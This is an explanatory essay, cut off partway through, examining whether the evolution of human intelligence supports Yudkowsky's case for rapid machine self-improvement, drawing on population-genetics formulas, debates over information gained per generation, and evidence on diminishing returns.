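# The evolution of human intelligence as a guide to machine self-improvement

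## What is the argument from evolution to self-improving machines?

Human intelligence arose through natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common over generations. Within a few million years, it made our ancestors' ape-sized brains about three times as large, and humans went on to invent farming, physics and computers. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as evidence of how quickly a machine could become more intelligent once it can work on its own design.

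In its simplest form, the argument is that selection of roughly steady strength took the human lineage from ape-like minds to human ones without progress slowing down, so improving a mind does not get steeply harder as the mind gets better. A machine that used its intelligence to improve itself would therefore not soon run out of improvements it had the resources to make. Since each improvement would also make it a better designer, its intelligence could increase quickly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out this argument at length.

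### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of machines that design better machines is older than the appeal to evolution. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Later writers quote a passage from his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

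The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated this reasoning as a chain of premises: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise is conditional on no disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention getting in the way. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI somewhat above human level to AI far above it. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner.

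Good's reasoning gives grounds for thinking that each machine could design a better successor, but not for thinking that the improvement would be of any particular size. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and that each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machines would then keep improving forever, but the total gain would never reach 20 points. Ruling this out requires something like what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, in a later reply that Yudkowsky quotes. It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Good offered no evidence on whether this or anything like it is true.

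### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's report examines the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Cognitive reinvestment means using a mind's output to improve that mind or build a better one, whether through more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. The returns are the gain in capability per unit of effort. To distinguish the possible outcomes, Yudkowsky borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes.

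In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then leveled off, because k was still below one. After a further pull of twelve inches, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

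How fast such a process grows depends on timing as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile were "delayed", meaning they came from the later breakdown of fission products rather than from fission itself. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appeared. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds of multiplication in both cases, but the average length of a round differs by a factor of more than a thousand. For a machine improving itself, a round would be short if it only had to rewrite its own software and long if it had to wait for a new chip factory.

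If k is below one for minds, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. Each improvement leads to a smaller further improvement, as in the halving example above, where k is 0.5. People who expect this outcome can point to the many computing problems in which each equal gain in performance multiplies the computation needed. For instance, the computing power a fixed chess program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead.

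A k slightly above one gives steady growth, which Yudkowsky calls intelligence combustion. The world economy already grows this way, as people reinvest what they produce and output compounds at a modest rate. AI would gradually take over mental work and the growth rate would rise, but no single system would get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had earlier published a debate as a book, but adds that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Growth could still be fast under this view, and Hanson had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

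The intelligence explosion corresponds to a k well above one with short rounds, and the first evidence Yudkowsky offers for it is human evolution. He connects evolution to self-improving machines through a step called "folding in". Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains from outside, and cleverer ancestors did not make it any better at improving brains. A self-improving machine does the improving itself, so as it gets cleverer it should move along the same curve of difficulty faster and faster. Yudkowsky's earlier blog post *Hard takeoff* (2008) compares this change to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it.

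Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, and uses the pile only as a simple case of a process that feeds itself. Estimating the k of a future AI system requires other evidence. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the neutron comparison beside the same evolutionary history, but with a different emphasis. It stresses that brains in the human lineage grew slightly bigger and better step by step, and that these small steps still opened a giant gap between humans and chimpanzees. That is a claim about thresholds, where a little more of the same thing has a large effect, and it could be true even if each step had been harder to achieve than the last.

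### What natural selection did, and when

Individuals differ partly because they carry different variants of genes, which their offspring inherit. Natural selection occurs when carriers of some variants leave more surviving offspring than carriers of others. For example, a variant might slightly improve memory for where fruit ripens, so that its carriers raise 103 young for every 100 that other individuals raise. Its share of the population will tend to grow each generation, though bad luck can still wipe it out while it is rare. If it survives that stage, it may spread until every member carries it. An individual's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring relative to the population average. New variants come from mutations, copying errors that arise regardless of what would be useful, so the process has no foresight. Selection pressure on a trait is how strongly that trait is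 linked to fitness, and cumulative selection pressure is the total over all the generations in question.

The broad effects of this process on the human lineage are fairly clear. Science News dates the first hominins, the members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage, to between 9 and 6 million years ago. The genus *Australopithecus* walked upright but had a roughly ape-sized brain. Its most famous skeleton, Lucy, is 3.2 million years old, according to The Scientist. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives adult braincase volumes of 391 to 568 millilitres for a southern African species of the genus and 307 to 461 for chimpanzees.

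*Homo erectus* appeared in Africa about two million years ago. It had human-like body proportions and later made two-sided stone handaxes. The Natural History Museum's *Homo erectus, our ancient ancestor* gives its brain size as about 550 to 1,250 cubic centimetres and reports that most scientists accept the species as an ancestor of modern humans. The oldest known remains of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and the typical brain volume for the species is around 1,350 cubic centimetres.

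Brains did not grow steadily larger in all hominins. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a small species with a braincase of around 430 cubic centimetres that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago. The argument from evolution concerns one line of descent, which people single out because it led to them.

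Yudkowsky summarizes the evidence by saying that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The report illustrates this with intervals of 3.2 million and 1.8 million years, but those figures appear to be the ages of fossils, not the gaps between them. Counting from Lucy, the earlier step took about 1.2 million years and the later one about 1.7 million. This correction makes the later step the longer one, but by much less than a factor of ten, so the claim still holds. A more serious problem is that species names do not mark equal steps in ability. Yudkowsky concedes this and relies instead on the general pattern in the record of throat anatomy, tools, campfires and brain volume.

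### Three curves that are easy to confuse

The phrase "without slowing down" could refer to any of three graphs. The first plots capability against time. If brain volume can stand in for capability, fossils give a rough idea of this graph, and it seems to bend upward. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found faster brain growth in the more recent lineages. The second plots selection pressure against time. The third plots capability against cumulative selection pressure, and it is the one that matters for machines because it relates improvement to the effort spent on it rather than to time.

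A lineage's gain in capability per year equals its gain per unit of selection pressure multiplied by the units of pressure per year. Its progress can therefore speed up because each improvement takes less selection pressure, because the pressure increases, or for both reasons.

In an invented example, capability rises by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points over four periods of equal length, so its curve against time bends upward. The table shows how the gain per unit of selection pressure depends on the assumed strength of selection in each period.

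| Period | Gain in capability | Gain per unit if pressure is 1, 1, 1, 1 | Gain per unit if pressure is 1, 2, 3, 4 | Gain per unit if pressure is 1, 4, 9, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |

Suppose capability rises by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points over four successive periods. If selection pressure is steady, returns increase, since each point takes less pressure in later periods. If pressure is 1, 2, 3 and 4, returns are constant, and capability plotted against cumulative pressure is a straight line. If pressure is 1, 4, 9 and 16, returns diminish, so the line bends down and each point takes four times as much pressure in the last period as in the first. A fossil record that showed only capability and dates would look the same in all three cases.

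Yudkowsky's reading changed between *Hard takeoff* and the 2013 report. *Hard takeoff* treats selection on hominins as constant and suggests that any acceleration probably came from existing adaptations making new ones possible, which amounts to increasing returns. The 2013 report accepts that selection pressure for intelligence almost certainly rose, because the more hominins did with their brains, the more their competition depended on intelligence. Linear returns would then be enough to produce the acceleration. This position is more careful, but it means that acceleration in the fossil record is no longer evidence that minds get easier to improve, and the case now depends on how much the pressure rose. Yudkowsky draws on the mathematics of how gene variants spread to argue that it cannot have risen enough to hide steeply diminishing returns.

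### What has to be true

The argument depends on four premises, any of which could be false. One is that the difficulty of evolving greater intelligence did not rise steeply between ape-like and human minds, where difficulty means the selection pressure needed for each further step, not the years it took. Another is that researchers know the evolutionary record well enough to tell. Fossil braincases show brain volume but not intelligence, and nobody can measure past selection pressure directly.

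The argument also depends on engineers doing at least as well as natural selection. Yudkowsky expects them to do far better, because an engineer can foresee problems and hold a whole design in mind, while selection can only keep or discard what mutation supplies. But some steps toward greater intelligence that were easy for selection may be hard for engineers.

The argument also assumes that a more capable system will improve itself faster, rather than lose its advantage waiting for hardware or experiments. This must continue past the human level, where the hominin record stops and there is no evolutionary data. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for building minds to become sharply harder just past that point.

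## How fast can natural selection improve a species?

How fast natural selection improves a species depends on how often helpful gene variants spread through it and how long that takes. Population genetics has a simple approximation for each. A new variant with selection coefficient s, the proportional fitness advantage it gives its carriers, has a chance of about 2s of spreading to every member of the population, which is called fixation. A variant that reaches fixation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

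Yudkowsky used the second formula in a blog post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), to show how slow natural selection is. In one example, a variant gives its carriers 3% more children in a population of 500,000. It would take about 875 generations to spread to everyone, or 17,500 years at 20 years per generation. The first formula gives it only a 6% chance of spreading that far, so most such mutations disappear.

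### The fate of a single variant

In a population of constant size, each copy of a gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, and each copy of a helpful variant leaves an average of 1 + s. With s = 3%, chance still eliminates about 36% of new helpful variants in their first generation.

To find the overall odds, let p be the chance that the variant's line of copies never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines from all of its copies in the next generation die out too. If the number of those copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, then:

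1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

When s and p are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2. Cancelling 1 − p from both sides leaves sp ≈ p²/2, so p ≈ 2s.

*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked this rule by simulating a new variant in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results followed the 2s line while s was small and fell below it as s grew. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general rule, which divides 2s by the variance in the number of offspring. A helpful variant is therefore less likely to become established in a species where a few lucky individuals have most of the young.

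The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. For a variant to reach fixation, this ratio must rise from about 1/N to about N, an increase by a factor of N². This takes ln(N²)/s = 2 ln(N)/s generations. The variant in the example takes about 285 generations to reach 1% of the population, another 305 to reach 99%, and 285 more to reach fixation.

Population size has little effect on this time because only its logarithm enters the formula. The same variant would need 768 generations in a population of 100,000. The strength of selection matters far more. A variant with an advantage of 0.3% takes ten times as long to spread and is a tenth as likely to do so. *evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007) cites Wen-Hsiung Li's textbook *Molecular Evolution*, which gives 2,900 generations for an advantage of 1% in a population of one million.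 The formula above gives 2,760, but the two figures agree if N counts gene copies, of which each individual has two.

These figures leave out the wait for the mutation itself. Another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), puts the copying error rate in mammals at about one per 100 million DNA bases per generation. A population of 500,000 has a million copies of each gene, so any particular one-letter change appears about once every 100 generations. Since only 6% of those succeed, a successful one appears about once every 1,700 generations, which is longer than it then takes to spread. In a population of 10,000, the wait would be more than 80,000 generations. The wait is much shorter for a trait that thousands of different mutations could improve, because some of them are likely to be present at any time.

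### Why complex machinery evolves in series

Suppose that variant B helps only individuals who also carry variant A. If 1% of the population carries A, only about 1% of B's carriers benefit from it. If B gives those carriers a 3% advantage, its average advantage is 0.03%, and its chance of fixation is 0.06% instead of the 6% it would be if everyone carried A. B will therefore usually spread only after A is common, and a variant C that depends on B will usually spread only after B is common.

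About 300,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, assuming six million years and 20 years per generation. If each beneficial variant takes 875 generations to spread, about 340 could have spread one after another, not counting any time spent waiting for mutations. In practice, the next variant can start to spread once the previous one is common, which might double the number.

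The benefit of a variant can also depend on whether other individuals have it, as might be true of a variant that helped with communication. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* points out that such variants reach fixation less often and more slowly, since they may give their carriers no benefit while they are rare.

Complex traits are also subject to this delay, because they are very unlikely to appear all at once. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, gives the example of a new sense organ or behavior that raises fitness by 20% but requires 40 yes-or-no choices to come out right. By chance, about one individual in a trillion would have the whole combination. The trait therefore has to evolve in stages, such as ten stages that each involve four choices and add 2% to fitness. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right four choices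 by chance, and the descendants of these individuals take about 130 generations to make up half the population. The ten stages together take about 1,300 generations, again without counting the time for useful mutations to appear.

### What recombination allows in parallel

Helpful variants that do not depend on each other can spread at the same time, but this works well only in species that reproduce sexually. In an asexual species, a variant that adds 50% to fitness and another that adds 1% will usually arise in different individuals. The descendants of the first individual then displace those of the second, and the smaller improvement is lost unless the same mutation happens again in the surviving line.

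Sexual reproduction avoids this through recombination, the reshuffling of two parents' genes. Some descendants inherit both variants, and selection can favor the two together, along with any number of others. Recombination does not reduce the 875 generations that each variant needs, and it does not help B to spread before A. It can even break up combinations of variants that work only as a set.

The number of variants that can spread in parallel therefore determines how fast a sexual species can improve overall. That number is limited because individuals can differ only so much in how many children they have, and selection on every variant depends on those same differences. Since the 1960s, researchers have disagreed about this limit by a factor of thousands.

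### The dispute over bits per generation

The dispute is about information, which researchers measure in bits. One bit cuts a set of possibilities in half. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, argued that a species gains information in proportion to the fitness it loses while better variants replace worse ones. To see why this might be so, suppose that half of each generation fails to breed. A variant's share of the population can then at most double each generation. Ten doublings take it from one individual in 1,024 to all of them, a gain of ten bits in ten generations. Kimura's figure for the lost fitness works out at about 0.29 bits per generation. On that basis, higher animals would have gained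 around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

Robert Worden extended the limit to sexual species in a 1995 paper and restated the result in the 2022 paper. If couples have n children on average, the species gains at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation, or one bit if they have four. The limit covers the whole body and all behavior, so the brain's share would typically be a fraction of a bit. Worden counts only information expressed in observable traits, and acknowledges that the mathematics was not rigorous.

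The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in a 1999 preprint and a 2003 textbook. In MacKay's model, each individual has a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles, and the fitter half survives to breed. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

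The square root comes from how much individuals differ. If a genome has 10,000 sites, each equally likely to be good or bad, the average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. Selecting the fitter half of the population raises the average by about 40. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next round can raise the average by nearly as much. Without recombination, the survivors' offspring are near-copies of their parents, and further progress has to wait for new mutations.

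Worden replied in 2022, after MacKay's death, that fitness is nothing like a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so their effects multiply, and one missing enzyme can stop the chain. In a brain, the right types of nerve cell must connect to each other and not to other types. Worden also objects that MacKay's count of good sites has no clear relation to the design of an actual animal.

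Multiplication alone does not justify the stricter limit. Ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, and selection in MacKay's model depends only on rank. Worden's point about parts that are useless without each other is much stronger, because selection cannot favor such parts separately. That kind of evolution is slow. In the 40-choice example, it gains 40 bits in 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. But the example follows only one trait. A sexual species could evolve other, unrelated traits during the same 1,300 generations, and the example sets no limit on how many.

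Under Worden's stricter limit, brains gained at most a tenth of a bit of design per generation. Over the roughly 100 million generations since brains first evolved, that adds up to at most about 10 million bits in any animal's brain. The rapid growth of the human brain took less than 1% of that time, so Worden concludes that at most a few percent of its design can be new and that most of the growth must consist of more circuits of the same kinds. The paper equates two million years with 10,000 generations, but at 20 years per generation it would be 100,000. Even 100,000 generations would add only 10,000 bits at that rate, a thousandth of the total.

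### Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte limit

Selection also has to protect existing genes from copying errors, and in 2007 Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much DNA it could protect. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* assumes about one bit of selection per generation in mammals and follows a rule biologists call "one mutation, one death". A severely harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while a mild one may spread to thousands of individuals before it causes a death, but removing either one takes one death. With one copying error per 100 million bases, selection could protect about 100 million bases. That is 25 megabytes at two bits per base, or about a thirtieth of the human genome's three billion bases.

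The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on a blog at the time that this limit applies to the amount of DNA that selection can protect at once, not to the amount of information it can add over the history of life. But both limits assume that selection supplies about one bit per generation, so if one fails, the other is in doubt.

Yudkowsky checked the calculation with a short program in which each couple had four children and the fitter half survived, but the results did not match. Wei Dai, a participant in the discussion of the post, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple the amount instead of doubling it. At the mammalian mutation rate, an inverse-square limit would be about ten million billion bases, millions of times the size of the human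 genome.

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a later summary by Yudkowsky, identifies the mistake. Even if each mutation leads to one death, one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who die tend to carry the most. For example, if individuals carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations with a standard deviation of 100, the fitter half will carry about 80 fewer than the average. The death of the other half can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per individual in each generation, rather than just one.

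Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, derived the same inverse-square relationship mathematically. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding flies, and asks how much a colleague could learn from the genome of a single released fly. For asexual flies, this amount grows only with the inverse of the mutation rate, as in Yudkowsky's original calculation. The full advantage of sex requires a population larger than about 1/(4 × the mutation rate). For mammals that is 25 million, far more than the 10,000 or so that geneticists use as the effective size of the human population.

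Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought that a limit of about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, since biologists do not see species gain thousands of bits per generation. That observation is weak evidence for a limit, because a species that already suits its surroundings may have few helpful changes left to make and so gain little information, even if selection could work faster in other conditions.

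### A proved bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that explains why the earlier answers differ so much. They measure information by comparing the outcomes that selection makes likely with those that mutation and luck would produce alone. If selection makes one particular base certain at a site where all four were equally likely, it adds two bits. If it only makes that base somewhat more likely, it adds a fraction of a bit. Their bound is:

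information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies between individuals and is at most about 1.44 times the variance in relative fitness. The limits of Kimura and Worden amount to C alone, so the new bound is about N times higher.

The extra factor is available only when selection on each variant is weak. Consider a single copy of a variant in a population of 1,024. Without selection, it has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching fixation. Selection could make fixation certain in one generation if only the carrier bred. That would add ten bits, but it requires such extreme fitness differences that C is also ten, which gives one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection only slightly changes the odds in a mostly random process, but it can add as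 many as N bits per unit of cost. Most of the cost of strong selection comes from making a variant spread quickly, and the speed doesn't affect the final result.

A single weakly selected site contributes almost no information, but a polygenic trait, one that many variants each affect slightly, can involve thousands of such sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of only 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, each of which affected fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 0.088 bits per site, or 88 bits across the whole trait, even though most individuals' fitness was within about 4% of the average.

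They also applied the bound to humans. With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the maximum is 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong and so less efficient, and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains. Some selection is also needed to maintain the information already in the genome.

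### A budget for human evolution

The table applies each rate to the 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees.

| Basis | Bits per generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's cost estimate | 0.29 | 11 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit with four children per couple | 1 | 37 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' bound with their example values | 600 | 22 megabytes |
| MacKay's model with three billion sites | about 55,000 | 2 gigabytes |

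The last total is impossible because the human genome holds only 750 megabytes at two bits per base. Even within the model, MacKay's rate cannot last that long, because it falls as bad sites become rarer, and nearly every site would be good after roughly 100,000 generations. The model also starts with good and bad versions of every site in the population, but most sites in a real species do not vary. The third total is the most that selection could have added under the stated assumptions, and the true figure could be far lower.

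These results partly support the claim that evolution is a weak optimizer. The claim holds up well for new machinery, since a helpful variant usually disappears, a successful one takes hundreds of generations or more to spread, and parts that depend on each other have to evolve in sequence. But the one-bit limit does not hold in general. If thousands of variants each make a small difference to a trait, selection in a sexual species can act on all of them at once and be much more effective than the slow spread of any one variant suggests.

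Under the one-bit limit, selection could have added at most 37 kilobytes to the design of an ape, and only part of that would have gone to the brain. This matters for machines because it would mean that a small amount of new design was enough to produce a human mind. A limit of 22 megabytes allows for much more new design. It also implies that natural selection is more capable than Yudkowsky's 2007 posts suggested, and so harder for engineers to outdo.

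A total in bits can't show how much selection each gain in intelligence took, because a few bits that prolong brain growth might raise intelligence more than thousands that fine-tune the immune system. The kind of change that produced the human brain matters more. If it was mostly many small adjustments, such as to the number of cells or the length of childhood, selection could have made them in parallel and quite efficiently. But new circuits whose parts were useless without each other would have had to evolve one step at a time.

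## Did each further gain in intelligence cost evolution more?

In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that later gains in intelligence were not much harder for evolution to produce than earlier ones, if they were harder at all. If natural selection had met steeply diminishing returns on the way to the human mind, brain growth should have stalled, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, and helpful mutations should have become too weak to spread. Yudkowsky sees no sign of any of these.

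The simplest evidence is the pace of evolution. If selection had stayed equally strong, a tenfold rise in difficulty would have made the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* take about 12 million years, but it took 1.7 million.

Selection on brains may not have stayed equally strong, however. In an extreme case that Yudkowsky considers, it became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, so the last 1.8 million years might contain as much selection on brains as all of their earlier history. Total selection is limited, but it can shift from one trait to another, and Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly did. Compared with scorpions, humans compete with each other far more through their brains and much less through armor.

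Despite such concentrated selection, the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex and many small adjustments, rather than a largely new organ. Yudkowsky argues that a few hundred thousand generations are too few to evolve a long sequence of parts that depend on each other, even under strong selection. The similarity to the chimpanzee brain is therefore no evidence that selection on brains was weak.

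The pace of change alone cannot show whether returns declined, because stronger selection could have hidden a decline. The rest of the argument is an attempt to limit how large that hidden decline could have been.

### One species far ahead

Yudkowsky would find it very surprising for one species to dominate in intelligence if returns were diminishing. He uses language as an example. If full grammar had been much harder to evolve than protolanguage, a hypothetical early form of speech with words but little syntax, human ancestors would have taken a long time to get from one to the other, and chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the meantime. He compares intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, but none has a poison so much better than the others' that it has taken over the whole niche.

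Chimpanzees would catch up in this way only if selection had acted on them in the same direction and with similar strength, and Yudkowsky's own account implies that it did not. If ability increased only with the square root of cumulative selection, doubling ability would take four times as much selection. A lineage with a hundred times as much selection on its brain would still end up with ten times the ability.

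A steeper curve would leave a smaller gap. If every tenfold increase in selection added one point of ability, the same lineage would be only two points ahead. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is therefore some evidence against very steep curves, but it is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for comparing it with the gap between chimpanzees and monkeys, and because part of the gap comes from culture rather than genes.

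Another passage of the same report gives a reason for the gap that could hold even if returns were diminishing. Countries can import each other's discoveries, which helps explain why China's economy was growing faster than Australia's. Chimpanzees could not import hominin improvements, because those improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

A species that leads in intelligence can also keep rivals from evolving. Intelligence is useful almost everywhere, and the first species to make weapons, clothing and boats can spread into the habitats where a second one might have evolved. By contrast, a snake with better venom does not stop a frog on another continent from becoming poisonous.

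The dominance of a single species is also recent. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as those of modern humans, survived until about 40,000 years ago. Humans have been without close rivals for less than 1% of the time since their lineage split from that of chimpanzees. An observer 100,000 years ago would have seen several closely matched species, as diminishing returns would predict. Those species shared most of their ancestry, so their similarity is weaker evidence than similar intelligence in a more distant relative, such as the chimpanzee, would be. The present lack of rivals is also weak evidence against diminishing returns, since it may be due more to extinction than to the difficulty of evolving human-like intelligence.

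### The floor under returns per mutation

Yudkowsky's most mathematical argument concerns single mutations. Mutations with small advantages rarely spread through a population, and those that do spread slowly. Brain evolution would therefore have nearly stopped if each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the last. Since it continued, Yudkowsky infers a lower limit on the advantage that each mutation brought.

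The table applies the formulas for the chance and time of fixation to a population of 500,000. The last column gives the total gain from 1,000 new helpful mutations, which is the number that reach fixation multiplied by the advantage of each.

| Advantage of each mutation | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Number fixed out of 1,000 | Total gain in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 60 | 180% |
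| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

If each mutation's advantage drops thirtyfold, from 3% to 0.1%, the total gain falls by a factor of 900, because each mutation is both a thirtieth as useful and a thirtieth as likely to spread through the population. The few that do spread take more than half a million years to do so, at 20 years per generation.

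Yudkowsky concludes that a small mental gap between chimpanzees and humans, a large amount of selection, and steeply falling returns per mutation cannot all have occurred together, because then "we wouldn't get much evolution, period". He argues that if geneticists find signs of very strong selection on hominin brains, people should infer that humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, not that brains had become harder to improve. This inference would hold even if the rate of genetic change had risen a hundredfold.

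However, the calculation holds the supply of helpful mutations fixed. A hundred times as many helpful mutations would make up for a tenfold drop in each one's advantage. Selection can also act on small advantages, because chance overwhelms it only when a variant's advantage falls below roughly 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. When N is 10,000, that threshold is 0.005%, which is one six-hundredth of 3%.

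Selection can act effectively on such weak variants if a trait is polygenic. Suppose that intelligence depends on 100 sites in the genome, each with a good and a bad version that are equally common. The average individual has 50 good versions, with a standard deviation of 5. If each standard deviation of intelligence adds 3% to the number of surviving young, each good version adds 0.6%. Selection then raises average intelligence by 0.03 standard deviations per generation.

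Suppose instead that intelligence depends on 10,000 sites. One standard deviation of intelligence is then 50 good versions, so each good version gives a reproductive advantage of only 0.06%. A new mutation with such a small advantage would need more than 40,000 generations to reach fixation in a population of 500,000. But average intelligence still rises by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation every 33 generations, because selection acts on a hundred times as many sites at once.

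In this second case, each variant is a tenth as useful, but evolution is just as fast. An engineer who had to find the improvements one at a time would need ten times as many for the same gain. So returns per change can fall a long way without slowing evolution, if the number of useful variants increases enough. The floor argument still mostly holds for new circuits whose parts have to evolve one at a time, because weaker advantages do slow that process.

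### Fitness and intelligence

The formulas describe fitness, not intelligence. A mutation's advantage depends on how much it improves thinking and on how much that improvement increases the number of surviving young. For example, an early mutation might add one point of ability when each point increases the number of surviving young by 3%. A later mutation might add only a tenth of a point, but by then hominins might compete so much through their brains that each point increases that number by 30%. Both mutations would have a 3% advantage and spread equally fast, even though the later one improves thinking only a tenth as much.

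Yudkowsky recognizes that this could hide diminishing returns, but he thinks that reading of the evidence is strained because small gains in ability would have to bring outsized gains in fitness. Yet he also accepts that competition shifted toward brains, and that shift could have had this effect.

Yudkowsky makes an explicit concession about runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and mates' preference for it spread together. A peahen that prefers long tails tends to have long-tailed sons, whom other peahens also prefer, so tails can grow far beyond what is good for survival. If early humans all tried to mate with whoever seemed slightly more intelligent, a tiny difference in ability could have made a large difference in the number of children. To the extent that this happened, Yudkowsky says, people should lower their estimate of how much the same gains would help a machine, because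 a machine working on protein folding gets no outsized reward for being slightly better.

Worden (2022), in *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, proposes that hunting or toolmaking may have favored early language, and that sexual selection then drove the rest of its evolution as people displayed their intelligence through conversation. Worden argues that improvements in language have sharply diminishing benefits for survival. People who spend hours finding food gain little from vocabularies of 50,000 words, or from replying to each other within a fifth of a second.

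The hypothesis would also explain why humans are so far ahead of other apes. Runaway selection in one species puts no pressure on other species to follow. Contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation, a single species could then be far ahead even though the survival value of intelligence was leveling off.

The evidence for Worden's account is thin. The human breeding population stayed at about 10,000 for most of the period in question, which Worden takes as a sign that language did not greatly improve survival. He concedes that better survival does not always lead to a larger population. Nobody has measured the benefit of faster speech in hunting, fighting or teaching a craft. An illustrative calculation in the paper puts the best brain weight for survival at 1.4 kilograms and the best for survival and mating together at 2.5 kilograms, nearly twice the human average.

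Fitness can also understate gains in ability. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a mutation that greatly improved thinking might add little to fitness if it also increased the need for food. Gains in fitness would then diminish because larger brains were harder for the body to support, even if intelligence itself was no harder to improve. A machine would need different resources to support greater intelligence.

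### Returns in Lenski's bacteria

Fossils cannot show how much selection each gain took, but experiments can come close by keeping the conditions of selection constant. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can later revive.

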